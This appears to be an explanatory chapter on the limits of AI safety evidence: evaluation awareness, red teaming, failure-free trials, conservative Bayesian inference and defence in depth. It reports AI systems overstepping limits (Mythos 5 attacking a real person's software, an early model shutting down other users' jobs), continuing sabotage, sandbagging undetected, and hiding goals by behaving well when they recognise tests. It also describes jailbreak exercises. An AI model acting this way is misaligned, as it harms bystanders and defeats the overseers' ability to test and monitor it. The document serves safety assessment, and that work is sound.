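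False alarms have little effect on what a clean result means, but they matter a great deal when the test flags an assistant. At 30% detection, the test would flag 30 assistants with hidden goals and 45 without, so most alarms would be false. UK AISI used an AI judge to look for sabotage in its tests of Claude models. The judge flagged a small number of cases, and when people reviewed a sample of them, all were false alarms (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*).

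### Where the prior comes from

Nobody has a record of how many past models had hidden goals, so the 10% is a judgement. One basis for it is how earlier models behaved in use. Anthropic relied partly on this for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released only to selected partners in April 2026 because of its skill at finding and exploiting security flaws. According to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and earlier models had been in use for some time without consistently defying their instructions, which was some evidence that the new model wouldn't either. But Anthropic gave this "continuity argument" less weight than before because Mythos Preview was so much more capable than Opus 4.6. The record of earlier models would also leave out any scheme that monitoring missed.

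People also use theory about training to estimate the prior chance that a model has a hidden goal, but their estimates differ widely. Someone who shares MIRI's pessimism would start with a high prior for a very capable system, while someone who thinks training mostly produces what it rewards would start with a low one. Experiments do not settle this disagreement. For example, OpenAI's o3 took covert actions in 13% of tests, but that is how often one model acted covertly, not the chance that a model has a hidden goal.

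The choice of prior makes a large difference to the answer:

| Prior | After a clean result, 80% detection | After a clean result, 30% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| 10% | 2.3% | 7.6% |
| 50% | 17% | 42% |

People with different priors can still agree on how strong the evidence is. If the test catches 80% of hidden goals, a clean result is 4.75 times as likely from an assistant without a hidden goal as from one with a hidden goal. If it catches 30%, a clean result is only about 1.4 times as likely. Publishing this ratio is more useful than reporting only that the model passed, because readers can apply the ratio to their own priors.

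### How awareness lowers the detection rate

A model with a hidden goal has a strong reason to behave well whenever it thinks it is being tested, while a model without one has little reason to change its behaviour, so evaluation awareness may barely affect its score. Awareness therefore makes the test least reliable for the models it is meant to catch. More capable models also tend to be better at recognising tests, and they could do more harm if they passed one by pretending.

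Suppose a developer's test finds 80% of hidden goals in models that don't recognise the test and none in models that do. If a scheming assistant would recognise the test 62.5% of the time, the test would find its hidden goal only 30% of the time (0.8 × 0.375). A developer that measured the 80% rate on flaws planted in models that never considered whether they were being tested would not know that the rate was lower for the scheming assistant.

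### How often do models suspect a test?

The simplest measure is how often a model mentions, in its reasoning or its answers, that it may be in a test. Souly and colleagues counted such remarks while models worked on simulated safety research. When the models could reason before answering, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a possible test in 36.3% of cases and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 in 17.1%. A mention does not mean the model was convinced. Models often raised the possibility and then carried on as if the work were real. GPT-5 never mentioned a possible test, but the researchers could not see its reasoning.

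A model can also suspect a test without writing anything about it. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, researchers looked for unspoken suspicion using an activation verbaliser, a tool that turns a model's internal activity into short descriptions in ordinary language. They removed the scenarios that openly mentioned testing and applied the tool to the start of each reply. About 29% of the test conversations contained unspoken suspicion. Of the individual replies, 7.6% showed awareness, mostly unspoken, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. In about 2,700 replies from real use of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, inside the company, only seven (0.3%) showed awareness.

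Anthropic considers 29% low enough to give, together with its other evidence, a reasonably comprehensive picture of how the model behaves in unusual situations. But the average may be misleading, because suspicion was particularly common in scenarios where the model faced shutdown, had great autonomy when the stakes were high, or discovered unethical or dangerous information. A test for scheming depends heavily on scenarios like the first two. The comparison with real use isn't quite fair either, because ordinary programming seldom resembles these scenarios, and Anthropic notes that suspicion might be more common in high-stakes real work.

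All of these figures are rough. When Anthropic tried a second way of reading the model's internal activity, the results agreed only weakly with those from the first. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) found problems with showing models transcripts and asking which ones come from tests. The ranking of models by awareness could change depending on which model had produced the examples of real use. Questions chosen because they worked well on one model could do little better than chance on another.

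### Does suspicion change what models do?

In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview played a shopping assistant for an illegal online market, and a user asked it to buy weapons-grade uranium. It refused, citing the dangers of nuclear proliferation, while the activation verbaliser described the conversation as a safety test. It would presumably have refused a real customer too. A model can therefore recognise a test and still behave well for other reasons. Anthropic also saw no obvious difference in alignment scores between the scenarios that made the model most suspicious and the rest.

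Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's suspicion that it was being tested to see whether this changed its behaviour. They recorded the internal activity of an early version of Mythos Preview on prompts in which an agent recognises a test, and on matching prompts in which it doesn't. The difference gives a direction within the model's activity. They then pushed the model away from that direction during the tests and compared the results with those from pushes in random directions. Misbehaviour rose moderately, mostly because the model cooperated more with people trying to misuse it. It still misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 did without the intervention. Deception rose only slightly, and no conversation scored above 4 out of 10 for it.

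If Mythos Preview had been hiding a goal only when it suspected a test, suppressing the suspicion should have made the goal easier to find. The experiment is some evidence that the model was not doing this, but the suppression was probably incomplete. Anthropic could not suppress the suspicion much further without making the model's output degenerate, and it did not repeat the experiment on the final version.

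For later models, awareness of being tested has made it harder to tell whether alignment improved at all. In July 2026, during a UK AISI cybersecurity test, Claude Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into the software project of a real person who had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) followed up with 100 simulated scenarios. Each gave a model a security exercise with a stated target, and the researchers measured how often the model tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise.

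| Model | Runs with an attempt | Main reason given in other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

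Two models have clean results, but neither is as reassuring as it looks. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because the attack seemed impractical, so it might attack more often if attacking were easier. Opus 5.5 held back for better reasons, but the newer Claude models were also much more likely to suspect a test of their alignment than Mythos 5, which raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore cannot say how much of the improvement since Mythos 5 comes from better alignment and how much comes from better recognition of tests.

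Suspicion can also make a model behave worse. A model that thinks the people and websites around it are simulated may see no harm in attacking them. In 89% of runs, Astra stated that the results of its actions were fabricated, so its 32% might overstate what it would do on the real internet. That is a poor reason to dismiss the result, because models can be wrong about what is real. In the July incident, Mythos 5 stated that its real target was simulated. *Deviant Machines* (2026) describes a similar incident at Anthropic, in which Mythos 5 repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation while acting on real systems. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model thinks nothing is real. That seems right, even though suspicion is a reason to trust a clean result less.

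### More realistic tests

The obvious remedy is to make tests harder to recognise. Souly and colleagues say that a model can recognise a test from its environment, such as unconvincing users or tools, or from the task itself. To improve the environment, they built a simulation that closely imitates Claude Code. They then ran real tasks in it, taken from their own institute's use of Claude Code. When they asked models to tell the simulated work from the real work, the best model was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

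The models could still tell the sabotage tests from real transcripts, because the work in the tests was more sensitive. This may be hard to avoid while AI systems rarely do such work. If they start doing it routinely, they should have the same suspicions in real use, and the tests would then be more representative.

Tests also need to become more realistic as models get better at recognising them. Anthropic reports that external testers tried a similar comparison on an early version of Mythos Preview, and the model identified real work with 78% accuracy. The testers found no sabotage when they simply gave the model a task. They advised caution about this result because the model could probably recognise the tests without mentioning it.

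They learned more by starting the model partway through a task that already contained small acts of sabotage. The early version of Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 12% of cases and a later version in 7%, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6. UK AISI also reports that Mythos Preview continues sabotage at roughly twice the rate of Opus 4.6, although Opus 4.7 doesn't seem to share the problem. These rates show a weakness that the ordinary tests missed, but they don't predict how often sabotage would happen in real use, where a model might never be in that position unless it had started the sabotage itself.

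A test should also require the model to act. Järviniemi and colleagues resumed the July task from a summary of the work so far, adding more and more evidence that the target was a real person. With enough evidence, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person, but it continued the attack in every run. Even when they added an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young warned about this gap between a model's answers and its actions.

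A test can miss a problem even if the model doesn't recognise it as a test. Anthropic held back the first usable version of Mythos Preview from wide internal use for 24 hours while staff ran about a dozen quick assessments. The staff found no evidence of a coherent hidden goal and recommended going ahead. Anthropic discovered the most concerning behaviours only later, during monitored internal use. In one case, a researcher asked an early version to shut down one job, and it shut down similar jobs belonging to every user, despite warnings to be careful.

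Anthropic later concluded that the 24-hour assessment had not put enough pressure on the model in long working sessions. The automated tester had trouble simulating such sessions, the worst behaviours were rare, and the small group of testers could not reproduce the variety of real use. The short deadline also encouraged the testers to look for blatant failures. In the invented plan, the detection rate therefore depends both on whether the assistant recognises the tests and on how closely they match its actual work.

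### Reading the model's reasoning

If a model might be behaving well only because it is being tested, evaluators could read its written reasoning to find out, but this works only if the reasoning remains informative. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model's "monitorability" has decreased, meaning that it is harder to detect misbehaviour by reading the model's reasoning. OpenAI calls the decrease "substantial" in a system card passage quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol had, and is less likely to include incriminating information. In some tests it deliberately underperformed without being caught.

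These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed Astra to avoid detection, so they show what Astra can do, not what it usually does. OpenAI reports that Astra breaks security and safety restrictions less often than Sol. Still, readers now have to treat every count of how often Astra mentions a test as a minimum for how often it recognizes one. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit models without depending on their written reasoning.

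Anthropic's tools for reading and altering internal activity are an early attempt at this. In a few training episodes, they revealed Mythos Preview considering how a grader would score its work when its written reasoning didn't mention this. But the readings also need interpretation, and nobody has shown how often the tools would reveal a carefully hidden goal.

Astra's other results show how hard it is to judge the model. On a new test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target, OpenAI reports 0% for Astra and 48% for Sol. On more than 54,000 simulated tasks based on internal programming work, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol, a much smaller improvement. UK AISI found that Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. These results don't contradict each other,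 because the tests measure different things, but a reader who saw only the 0% would be far too confident in the model. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should consider such an absence alongside the findings on awareness and monitoring.

### Observing real use

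Studying real use avoids the problem of unrealistic tests, and it is how Anthropic found the worst behaviour of the early versions of Mythos Preview. It also gives developers enough data to see very rare events. Anthropic's monitoring found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million Claude Code transcripts, a rate that a few thousand tests could not have measured.

But a developer learns about a failure only after the model has had the chance to do damage. The monitor can also miss failures. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 in Anthropic's own incident, because the model's mistaken reasoning made its actions look justified. Even if the monitor finds nothing, a scheming model may not have found a good opportunity yet. A developer should therefore start with uses in which a failure would be limited and reversible, and treat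 the first months of use as further testing.

### How much should awareness count?

A scheming model would have to recognise nearly every test to produce a clean result, which is one reason to worry less. If it suspected 29% of tests, independently of one another, the chance that it would suspect all of ten tests is about four in a million. But suspicion clusters in certain kinds of scenario, so a model could recognise nearly all of the tests that matter while missing hundreds of harmless ones.

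People also behave better when someone is watching, and they don't necessarily have a secret plan. Transformer reports that Anthropic's researchers took roughly this view of Claude Sonnet 4.5. This is a reasonable defence of the model's motives, but it doesn't help a developer who needs to know how the model behaves when nobody seems to be watching. According to *Deviant Machines*, when researchers told Mythos 5 that no outside observer would see its answers, it was more willing to admit that its actions might have caused harm.

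Anthropic's suppression experiment is still the best evidence for worrying less. Together, the experiment and the model's record in use make it fairly unlikely that Mythos Preview had a coherent hidden goal that went undetected because the model knew it was being tested. But the experiment does not establish that the tests have a high detection rate, because if the model had no hidden goal, the experiment could not show how often the tests would find one. The next model may also be better at recognising tests.

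The developer in the invented plan could measure that rate by planting hidden goals in copies of the assistant and training them to behave well whenever they suspect a test. If the test still found 80% of those goals, the developer would have some basis for the 2.3%. Until then, it should plan for a detection rate of around 30% and design its monitor and access limits so that even a scheming assistant would have at most a 2.6% chance of causing a catastrophe.

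## How much do red teaming and failure-free trials prove?

The developer in the invented plan can look for failures it hasn't seen yet by hiring a red team or running random trials. Red team members choose each attempt based on the last one. In random trials, evaluators draw tasks in the same proportions as users will set them and count the failures.

A red team can disprove the claim that nobody can get past the safeguards by finding one way past them, however many attempts failed first, but the claim may still be false if the team finds nothing. Random trials estimate how often the assistant fails. One failure in 10,000 trials does not disprove a claim that failures are rare, and zero failures put an upper limit on the rate.

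The same AI systems can look quite safe when judged by their average failure rate and unsafe when judged by whether repeated attacks eventually succeed. In a 2025 competition run by the security company Gray Swan, participants made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 AI agents to break their rules, and just over 60,000 of them, or about 3%, succeeded. Yet nearly all the agents broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 attempts. An attacker who finds one method that works can reuse it, so a low average failure rate is little protection against deliberate misuse. The average is more relevant to accidents such as misread instructions, where nobody chooses the tasks to cause harm. Scheming is more like an attack, because the model would choose when to misbehave.

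### When a failed search is informative

When a red team finds nothing, the defence may be strong or the search may have been poor. AISI points out that a developer who relies on such a result also needs a positive argument that the search was reliable, for instance that the team was capable and had good incentives.

As with the tests for hidden goals, the strength of the evidence depends on the detection rate. If the team would find a serious hole 90% of the time, a failed search is ten times as likely without a hole as with one. At 20%, it is only 1.25 times as likely. A developer could estimate the rate by leaving a known hole open and seeing whether the team finds it. Otherwise it has to judge from how it ran the exercise:

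- **Skill.** The team should be at least as good as the people who will attack the real system.
- **Time.** Real attackers may have months, and there may be thousands of them.
- **Access.** The team should know exactly how the safeguards work, as under Google DeepMind's plan.
- **Incentive.** The team should earn more for finding a hole than for reporting that there are none.
- **Stopping rule.** The developer should fix the length of the exercise and the definition of success beforehand. Otherwise it can stop during a quiet spell, or decide afterwards that an embarrassing find doesn't count.

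An Anthropic exercise did well on several of these points. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a defence in which separate AI models screen conversations with Claude for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic offered rewards through HackerOne, a company that pays people to find security flaws. Participants looked for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Nobody found one in an estimated 4,720 hours of trying (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). The estimate relies partly on self-reported hours, so it may be too high.

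In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a later version of the defence, which refused fewer harmless requests. Within about a week, four people had passed all eight levels of the challenge, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The two exercises tested slightly different systems, so the second does not show that the first team was careless. The paid exercise was good evidence that the defence took a lot of skilled effort to beat, but it would have been poor evidence that nobody could beat it.

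The definition of success matters too. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a January 2026 paper about a newer version, counts a response as a success if it earns at least half the score of a response from a model without safeguards. Participants have to find a strategy that works on all eight target questions. These rules are sensible for measuring universal jailbreaks, but somebody with a particular weapon in mind may need only one answer, and an answer that earns 40% of the unsafeguarded model's score might still help an expert. It is also hard to measure how much effort participants put into attacks. The researchers counted queries only from participants whose requests the classifiers refused more than 5% of the time, to leave out people who were using their free access for something else.

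### The rule of three

Random trials give a more precise answer. Suppose the assistant completes *n* independent tasks without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this happening is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

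*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Under the rule of three, the upper bound on the failure rate after 10,000 clean trials is 3 in 10,000, so the developer has not excluded a rate that high. If the assistant does 100,000 tasks in its year of deployment, that rate would mean 30 failures.

For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a program that handles 4,602 demands without failing, which lets its assessors claim with 99% confidence that it fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000.

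*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that 95% confidence in a bound on the failure rate means that if the true rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%. This is different from a 95% chance that the rate is below the bound, which an assessor needs a prior to calculate, as in the calculation for hidden goals.

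The rule also depends on conditions that are easy to break. Bishop and colleagues list two: the judge of each trial must report a failure if and only if there was one, and the trials must represent real use. If the developer's graders notice only half of the assistant's failures, the bound doubles to 600 per million. The count also leaves out any kind of failure that the graders don't look for.

The trials must also be independent. Suppose the 10,000 trials are 100 variations on each of 100 tasks, and the assistant fails on either all variations of a task or none. The developer then has the equivalent of 100 trials, and the bound is 30,000 per million. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that, in the worst case, ignoring even the slightest correlation between failures can lead to dangerously optimistic claims.

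As with red teaming, the developer should fix the number of trials in advance and report every run. One failure in 10,000 trials would raise the bound only to about 470 per million. But a developer might make a small repair after each failure and start again until it gets 10,000 clean trials in a row. If the repairs achieve nothing and the true rate is 300 per million, each attempt has a 5% chance of reaching 10,000 trials without a failure. In 20 attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 64%.

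The rule also gives a rough bound for the 4,720 hours of red teaming. If every hour had the same chance of producing a universal jailbreak, the 95% upper bound on the discovery rate would be about one per 1,600 hours. A thousand people working at the same time would reach that total in under two hours. Even this bound is optimistic, because participants differ in skill and many of them try similar things.

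### Why testing cannot show very low failure rates

The developer can also use the rule to work out how many trials it needs. Its limit is a 1% chance of catastrophe in 100,000 tasks, or one in 10 million per task. To show with 95% confidence that the risk is within this limit, the developer would need 30 million trials without a catastrophic action. To show that misread instructions alone stay within their share of that limit, a 0.3% chance, it would need 100 million.

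Engineers faced this problem with aircraft. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a flight system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. Testers running a single copy would wait about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, on average to see it fail once. With 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years, and Butler and Finelli thought that budgets rarely allowed more than ten.

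Reaching the target can still take impractically long if testers repair each fault they find and project the improvement forwards. Butler and Finelli applied this method to records of six programs, assuming that the early trend would continue perfectly. In one program, testers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why repairs bring diminishing returns. Faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so those that remain cause failures less often, and removing them helps less. In a military-style command and control system, total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the expected time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third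 of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini see no way to rule this out except by running the system for another long period without failures. This is a particular problem for AI developers, who often repair a model by training it further, which can change its behaviour on unrelated tasks.

Littlewood and Strigini also calculate how likely a system is to keep working. If an observer starts with no particular beliefs about a system and then sees it run for a time *t*₀ without failing, the chance that it runs for a further time *t* without failing is

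*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

The system therefore has a 50:50 chance of lasting as long again. The same calculation works with tasks instead of hours. The invented assistant has completed 10,000 clean trials and has 100,000 tasks ahead, so its chance of getting through them without a failure is 10,000/110,000, or about 9%. To raise that chance to 99%, the developer would need 9.9 million clean trials, compared with 30 million under the classical rule. Littlewood and Strigini say the two approaches generally agree to within a factor of ten unless the observer has very strong prior beliefs.

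A good record with earlier products gives only limited assurance about the next one. If a company has used the same methods on *n* products and all of them met the target, an observer with no other information should put the probability that the next one will meet it at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After five successes this is 6/7, which leaves a 14% chance of failure. Even this estimate assumes the next product resembles the earlier ones, and a more capable AI model may not.

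In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their earlier argument and found its basic message still valid. They denied having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, though some readers believed they had. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing people can afford. Fast, cheap computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but this made other doubts more important, such as whether the test equipment and the method of judging each result could be trusted.

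If each task takes an hour, a developer running 10,000 copies of an AI assistant could finish 30 million trials in 125 days. This would be expensive, but not unreasonable for a large company. It would be harder to produce 30 million tasks that resemble real work and to recognise a catastrophic action in any of them. The developer would have to leave most of the grading to other AI models, and at this scale, a kind of failure they reliably miss would matter far more than the number of trials.

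### Conservative Bayesian inference

If tests alone can't show that a system is safe enough, assessors have to combine them with other evidence, such as its design. Bayesian statistics allows this, but it normally requires a prior distribution that gives a probability for every possible failure rate, and nobody can honestly supply one. Zhao and colleagues point out that people often choose a distribution for its mathematical convenience instead, and that this is risky when the tests show few or no failures, because the result then depends heavily on that choice.

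Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) is the best reply so far. The assessor states only the beliefs they can defend, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is below some target. Of all the prior distributions that fit those beliefs, the assessor then uses the one that leads to the most pessimistic conclusion.

Bishop and colleagues consider an expert who is 99% confident that a system fails on fewer than 0.05% of demands, but who can't say how often it fails if that belief is wrong. In the worst case, a wrong belief means the system always fails, so the expert has to assume an overall failure probability of about 1.05%. After only 50 trials without a failure, the figure falls to 0.057%, because a system that always fails could not have passed them. Further clean trials can lower the figure only slightly, and never below 0.05%, because the expert gave no reason to believe the system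 is any better than that.

Zhao and colleagues apply CBI to self-driving cars. Let *ε* be a strict engineering target and *θ* the prior confidence that the car meets it. After *n* miles without a fatal accident, the lowest confidence that the rate is below a less strict limit *p* is

*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ / [*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ].

In this worst case, a good car just meets the target and a bad car just exceeds the limit, so failure-free miles provide the least evidence for telling them apart. In the examples below, the target is a hundred times stricter than the limit. For cars, the limit is the 2013 fatality rate of human drivers in the United States. The last column applies the same formula to the invented assistant, with a limit of one catastrophic action in 10 million tasks.

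| Basis for 95% confidence | Miles without a fatality | Tasks without a catastrophic action |
|---|---|---|
| CBI, 90% sure beforehand that the target is met | 69 million | 7.5 million |
| Rule of three, no prior | 275 million | 30 million |
| CBI, 10% sure beforehand that the target is met | 476 million | 52 million |

Strong prior evidence cuts the required testing to about a quarter, while weak evidence makes CBI more demanding than the classical rule. Neither helps the hypothetical developer much. Its 10,000 clean trials would raise a starting confidence of 90% only to 90.01%.

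The outcome therefore depends mostly on where the 90% comes from. Zhao and colleagues suggest giving a car a separate safety system, such as one that stops the car, and keeping that system simple enough for engineers to verify with conventional methods. The invented developer could similarly use a small, ordinary program to block the assistant from deleting any file that has no backup. Engineers could have good reason to be highly confident in that program, but not in the neural network itself.

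The same is true of the belief that a system has no faults at all. Bishop and colleagues show that if an expert gives this even a small probability, enough failure-free trials will push the estimated failure probability towards zero. They think an expert might reasonably hold such a belief about a very simple, formally verified system, but it would be hard to defend for a large language model.

CBI also makes clear how much the leftover doubt costs. If an expert has a doubt *x* about a claim that the probability of failure is below *y*, then before any testing the overall probability could be as high as

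*x* + *y* − *xy*.

In the invented plan, we can treat the year as a single trial with a risk limit of 1%. If the developer argues that the risk is at most 0.5%, it must be at least about 99.5% confident in that argument to stay within the limit. The 95% confidence that statisticians often use would be far too low.

Assessors can still misuse CBI by taking the worst-case prior for one question and using it to answer another. The worst prior for estimating the failure rate is not the worst for predicting a year without failures, and Zhao and colleagues warn that reusing it always makes the results too optimistic. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) works out the worst case for future operation without failures, which is closer to what the invented developer wants to know.

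Poor records can also undermine the method. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a monitor that can fail by intervening when it should not or by missing a real danger. If the log records only that the monitor failed, assessors who try to be cautious about which kind of failure it was may still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. The invented developer's monitor can fail in the same two ways, so its log should record each kind separately.

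### Forecasting rare behaviour from small samples

The rule of three treats every clean trial alike, even if the model nearly failed in some of them. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) explains that if a behaviour is much rarer than one in *n*, a sample of *n* outputs will almost always contain no examples of it, so counting failures can't distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰.

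Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information out of each query. A language model can respond to the same query in different ways, so a query that it refuses nearly every time may still have a small chance of producing a harmful answer. They call this chance the query's elicitation probability. Their method has four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability *p* of each query in a small test set, either by sampling many answers or by calculating the probability of a particular harmful answer directly.
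2. Convert it to a score, −log(−log *p*), which spreads out the very small probabilities.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to a share of one in *n*, where *n* is the number of queries expected in deployment. This gives the probability to expect from the worst query.

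For example, with 1,000 test queries, researchers can see how the scores rise between the top 1% and the top 0.1%. They then extend that trend in a straight line to the top 0.001%, where the worst of 100,000 queries should be. A straight line is a reasonable guess because the most extreme values follow the same mathematical pattern in many kinds of data.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests to Claude models for instructions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000. Some misses were large, and the average error across the main experiments was about a factor of 50. The method forecast too low a value in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a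 simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. This is an important advantage because a forecast that is too low would falsely reassure the developer.

They also forecast how often a model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers when given different instructions by the companies deploying it. The forecasts were fairly accurate, but the questions were multiple choice, and a model's answers may not match what it does as an agent.

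The method can also reveal a danger that testing any single query once or twice would probably miss. If each of 100,000 queries has a one-in-100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%.

The invented developer could use the method to forecast the worst of its 100,000 tasks from a test of 1,000, which is within the range Jones and colleagues tried. This would take more work than it did for them, because the assistant's tasks can take hours and the developer might have to repeat each one a hundred times. Jones and colleagues suggest reducing the work by stopping early on queries that are unlikely to be among the worst. The forecast would still be uncertain by a factor of ten or more, so it would be better for deciding which tasks to restrict than for proving that *m* is below 0.3%.

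### When use differs from the tests

All these methods assume that real use resembles the tests. Suppose 1% of the assistant's real tasks are of a kind the developer never tested, such as work on another company's computers. The 10,000 clean trials provide no evidence about those tasks, and the assistant might fail on every one. The bound then rises from 300 failures per million to about 10,300. Nearly all of those failures come from the untested 1%, so more trials of the old kind would hardly lower the bound.

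CBI can account for some of this doubt. Zhao and colleagues imagine a car that has driven 69 million miles in one city without a fatality, enough for 95% confidence that it is as safe as a human driver there. Its maker wants to use it in a second city. If the maker is certain that the second city is no more dangerous, the car needs no further testing. If the maker is 99% sure, the car needs about 19 million more fatality-free miles in the second city. If the maker is 80% sure, the car needs about 170 million, which is more than it needed in the first city.

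Collecting more evidence in the first city doesn't always help. Up to a point, a long clean record there suggests that the car is safe in both cities. An extremely long one suggests that the first city is unusually easy for the car. Doubt about whether the second is as easy then starts to outweigh the good record, and the maker needs to do more testing in the second city. In another example, *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) finds that with 200 clean trials in the new setting, adding 1,000 from the old one raised confidence from 84% to 90%, where it levelled off. Zhao and colleagues use the same calculation for a new version of the software, so an AI developer could use it to decide how much to retest after an update.

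Forecasts of rare behaviour have the same weakness. Jones and colleagues drew their test and deployment queries from the same source, and did not study users who change their requests in response to the model's answers, as a real attacker would. A red team does adapt, but its result also applies only to the system it attacked. If the developer later gives the assistant access to email, attackers gain a route that the team never tried.

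The numbers can be even more misleading if the model reacts to the test. If a scheming assistant recognises 95% of the trials and behaves well in them, only the other 500 trials are evidence of how it acts unobserved, and the bound rises to 6,000 per million. If it recognises all of them, no number of clean trials should change the developer's confidence, so a prior of 90% stays at 90%. Jones and colleagues' method would also fail, because the assistant's elicitation probabilities would be close to zero in the tests and the line would start in the wrong place.

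One response is to gather evidence gradually from real use. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) argues that aircraft certification can work this way. A new aircraft type might make only about 1,000 test flights, far too few to support a claim about the hundred million or more flights the fleet may eventually make. But regulators need confidence only in the first six months, when few aircraft are flying. If those months pass without a failure, that record supports a claim about the next six months, when the fleet is larger.

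The invented developer could do the same by allowing the assistant only 1,000 real tasks at first. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an assistant with 10,000 failure-free trials has a 91% chance of completing those 1,000 tasks without a failure, compared with 9% for the full 100,000. This is a sensible way to learn about ordinary mistakes, but a scheming assistant could complete the first 1,000 tasks without failing and still be waiting for a better opportunity.

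## Do several imperfect safeguards add up to a safe plan?

No single test or trial can show that the research assistant is safe enough, so the invented developer has to combine several safeguards. Engineers call this defence in depth. A system has several protections against the same failure and stays safe as long as one of them works. People often compare the protections to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in it. An accident happens only when holes in every slice line up. Google DeepMind's plan relies on defence in depth against misuse, and OpenAI lists it among its core safety principles.

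Combining imperfect safeguards is appealing because, if they fail independently, their probabilities of failure multiply. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares one technique that fails 1% of the time with ten that each fail 10% of the time. If the ten fail independently, and harm requires all of them to fail, the chance of harm is one in 10 billion. If they always fail together, the chance is 10%, which is worse than with the single technique.

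In the invented plan, a flaw has to get past a remedy in training, a test before release and a monitor during use. Suppose each of these misses 10% of flaws. If they are independent, the share that gets past all three is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%.

This is right only if the test catches 90% of the flaws that training left in place, and the monitor catches 90% of those the test missed. Flaws that earlier safeguards missed are probably harder to catch than average, so a developer who measured each safeguard separately could easily be too optimistic.

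### Common-cause failure

In a common-cause failure, one cause makes several safeguards fail together. The beta-factor model is a simple way to account for this. It assumes that a share *β* of each safeguard's misses has a cause that defeats all the safeguards, and that the remaining misses are independent. If each of three safeguards misses a share *q* of flaws, the share that gets past all three is approximately

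*βq* + [(1 − *β*)*q*]³.

With *q* and *β* both at 10%, this is 1% + 0.07%, or about 1.07%. So if the safeguards share only a tenth of their misses, about ten times as many flaws get through as would if the safeguards were independent.

| Share of misses in common (*β*) | Flaws that get past all three |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% |
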